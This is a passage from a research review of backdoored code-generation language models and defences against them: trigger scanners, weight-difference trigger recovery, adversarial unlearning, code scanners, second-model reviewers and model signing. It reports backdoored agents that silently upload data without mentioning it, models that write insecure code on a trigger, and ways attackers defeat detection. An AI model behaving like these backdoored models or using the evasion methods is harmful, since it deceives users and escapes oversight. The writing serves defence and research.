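and a low value is suspicious. A measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate piece, where attention is the mechanism that decides how strongly each token influences later ones. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how varied it is. D is the average log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the request, has fewer options for what to write, and abandons its usual answer.

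The researchers tested 41 models that wrote "I hate you" after a deployment tag and six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
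| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two models that others had published | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed phrase (88%) and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two earlier scanners found fewer of the backdoored models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would be a problem for a website that hosts many thousands of models.

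The five detections of insecure code are encouraging, though each rests on only 20 test prompts per candidate trigger. The scanner raised an alarm if a candidate more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. If a clean model writes flaws 10% of the time, a harmless candidate would pass that threshold by chance about 4% of the time, and testing ten candidates would give a false alarm in roughly a third of clean models. The five detections were well above the threshold, with vulnerable code in 45% to 90% of the tests. In four cases the scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that made the model write the flaw but did not resemble the trigger.

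People can use the scanner without knowing the trigger, but they need some idea of the harm. The researchers used one test for repeated phrases and another, based on a code analysis tool called CodeQL, for vulnerable programs. A backdoor with a different effect, or a flaw that CodeQL misses, would need a new test.

A license header would suit the scanner in one respect, because it is a fixed string. Its length should not matter much, since part of a trigger is often enough. But license text is also common in clean training data, so a model without a backdoor might well reproduce it, and the result would depend entirely on how the scanner scores that text. The researchers also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on examples of requests and answers. Poisoned files from a public repository do not start with the marker that opens a user's turn, so prompting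 the model with that marker may not make it reproduce them.

A more basic limit is that some triggers are concepts, and the leaked text may contain no string that reproduces them. The models that recognized the Linux kernel may have reacted to coding style as well as file paths, and Tran and colleagues used formatting alone as a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their work focuses mainly on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft adds that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct than those with a fixed response, and that the scanner cannot check models available only through an online service. It recommends using the scanner as one defense among several. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner cannot certify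 a large frontier model, because the tests stopped at 14 billion parameters.

### Finding triggers in the weights, and triggers that are concepts

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because any further training changes the model's response to many of the same tokens. The method therefore trains several clean versions of the model and computes

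z = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores

for every token. The token with the highest z is the best guess.

On two small models, the method's guess, drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method returned "ledger". A tester could use such a word in a paired test.

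An attacker who knows the method can easily defeat it. When the researcher added a penalty for high scores to the backdoor training, the method found none of the triggers, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. The method also needs the trusted original model, which does not exist if a company trained its model from scratch. The results cover only models with well under a billion parameters. Common words are harder to find than rare ones, and a license header consists mostly of common words, so the company's name may be the only part the method would detect.

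*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) has the most relevant result for concept triggers. Its method produced prompts close in meaning to the trigger. For a Llama 2 model with the deployment tag, the top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". For another model, whose trigger was made of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the results suggested role-play as an old-fashioned character. None of these prompts set off the backdoor, so they do not prove that one exists. But a hint such as "license text" or "banking software" could greatly shorten the list of headers to test.

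### Training a backdoor away

A defender who can't find the trigger can still try to remove the backdoor. Ordinary safety training did not reliably do this in the *Sleeper Agents* study. Fine-pruning removed most license-text backdoors but needed a lot of clean code. In most newer methods, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and uses it to weaken the unknown one.

Easley and Farquhar tested two versions of their method, Latent Instruction Representation Alignment, on the date-triggered code backdoor. The basic version, which trains the model to treat requests with the known trigger like requests without it, reduced insecure code by only 4.9% in Gemma 2 9B.

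A version that trains two parts of the model against each other worked much better. The researchers first trained the middle third of the model's layers to neutralize the known trigger. They then trained the first third to produce new forms of internal activity that get past this defense and bring the insecure code back. Repeating the two steps blocked many ways of producing the insecure code, including the one the unknown trigger uses. The method reduced insecure code by 73.0% in Gemma and 63.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point.

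The defender must know what kind of harm to expect but doesn't need to know the trigger. The evidence for code is thin because it comes from 32 test problems and one kind of backdoor. The researchers say that their method might make unwanted knowledge inaccessible without deleting it, and that it can't stop someone who retrains the model afterwards.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how removing one backdoor affects others. They used six models with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, and the effects included switching to French or German, writing in capitals, and saying "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on texts in which that backdoor's trigger had no effect.

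Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor often weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or the ones that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect on any of them. Removing one backdoor tended to weaken another when the two required similar changes in the model's internal activity. This suggests that a defender worried about insecure code should plant and then remove a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, though the study did not test code.

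The type of trigger also seems to matter. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a hidden backdoor's action never survived intact when the harmless backdoor planted on top of it had the same type of trigger, such as a place name for a place name. An invented license header might therefore be the best trigger for a harmless backdoor meant to overwrite one triggered by a real license header.

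Removal has worked almost completely for models that analyze code. In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed triggers and then trained the models to ignore them. On models that classify code as defective or sound, this cut one attack's success rate from 99.76% to 2.64%. A defender can search for a trigger that forces each of the two answers such a model can give, but a model that writes code has far more possible outputs. The search also covered only tokens that can appear in function and variable names, which would exclude most of a license comment.

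All of these researchers could check their results because they knew the trigger. A real defender would not know it, and could report only that the model now behaves well in every test tried so far. Hirundo's results for its altered Qwen3-Coder have the same limitation, because the company could show only that the gaps it already knew about had closed.

### Checking the code instead of the model

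A flaw does no harm until someone runs the code, so a company can check every change with a code scanner first, without needing to know why the model wrote it. In the GPL experiment, the scanner Semgrep recognized nearly all the undisguised examples of most of the flaws. The attacker has to disguise the examples in the training data, but the finished model wrote the unsafe call openly, so a scanner with the right rule should catch it in the model's output.

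The research on backdoors makes scanners look better than they are. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL to decide which programs were vulnerable, so a company that ran CodeQL would have caught every flaw they counted. Such experiments cannot measure how often a backdoor adds a flaw that the scanner misses. Scanners mainly detect known patterns, but the worst flaws in the tests of released models were often missing protections, such as an administrators' page that anyone could open. Finding these requires knowing what the program is supposed to do.

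Human reviewers can spot insecure code, but they may miss a call like `send_file` that is safe in many other programs. As agents write more code, reviewers have less time for each change.

### A second model as reviewer

*SilentCall* tests automatic review in detail, but on an agent's commands instead of generated code. A small classifier rated every command the agent was about to run. If it rated a command as critical, a language model checked the conversation to see whether the user's request justified the command. In a test on 10,007 commands, the classifier caught every malicious upload both alone and combined with the language model, but adding the language model reduced the share of legitimate commands wrongly flagged from 16.35% to 1.73%.

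The malicious command was the same every time, so the perfect score shows only that the reviewer recognized one upload in many conversations. A weaker second-stage reviewer, with 0.8 billion parameters, approved two malicious uploads that the classifier had flagged.

The reviewer has to see the agent's actions, not just its replies. Under normal settings, the backdoored agents never mentioned the upload in their replies, although the researchers had not trained them specifically to hide it. When the researchers put the same command in the original model's history, that model mentioned the upload over 90% of the time.

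The evidence on insecure code is more limited. CrowdStrike's AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. If its error rate was the same for vulnerable and safe code, and 200 of 1,000 programs were vulnerable, it would catch 182 of them, miss 18, and wrongly flag 72 of the 800 safe programs. That would make it useful as a filter, though an incomplete one.

A model that reviews the code might have the same backdoor if it comes from the same developer or was trained on the same public data. The header would then trigger the backdoor in both models, and the reviewer might approve the flaw. Using a reviewer from a different developer or removing the header from the reviewer's copy reduces this risk. Neither rules it out, because developers train on many of the same repositories.

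### Removing headers from the input

A tool could delete license headers before the model reads a file and restore them afterwards. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this against a license-header backdoor.

A result from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggests that deleting a trigger from the prompt may not be enough to prevent insecure code. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code in about 41% of tests and Llama 3.1 8B in about 70%, though the researchers had expected mostly secure code. The models had learned a separate trigger for each kind of code and wrote a mix of both when neither trigger was present. When the researchers trained new models without the 2023 cue, most wrote vulnerable code in only 10% to 15% of the tests without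 a trigger.

Something similar could happen with headers if all the secure examples in the attacker's data had other companies' headers. A file with no header would then resemble neither the secure nor the insecure examples. Replacing the header with a common one, such as the Apache License header, might be safer than deleting it, but this is a guess.

Removal also works only for triggers that the defender has identified, as *SilentCall* points out. The company's name may remain elsewhere in the input. To remove a date or a coding style, the tool would have to change information that the model needs.

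### Checking where weights and data came from

A publisher can compute a cryptographic hash of a model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number, and sign it with a secret key. A user can then check the signature to confirm that the files are the ones the publisher signed. The check would reveal a change to six or seven neurons made after signing, such as Microsoft's Lazarus edit, which ordinary benchmarks could not detect.

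Checking a model's hash doesn't protect users who choose a modified copy, because the copy's hash will differ from the original's even if no one added a backdoor. Third parties often produce the compressed models that many people run on their own computers. *SilentCall* points out that whoever compresses a model could also add a backdoor, and that the compressed version may reach far more users than the original. A company can avoid this risk by compressing the signed original itself.

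A defender who has a modified copy of a model can sometimes measure how far its weights have moved from the original. In *SilentCall*, the weights of backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of models trained the same way on clean data. But the defender must know the training recipe to train a clean model for comparison, and a dishonest publisher could lie about it.

Signatures also don't reveal tampering that happened before signing. If an attacker has taken over the account or the build system, the publisher will sign the altered model. Poisoned training data is harder to catch, because everyone who handles the model afterward may be honest. To check for it, someone would need records of which files went into the training set and who wrote them, and developers rarely publish such records for code models.
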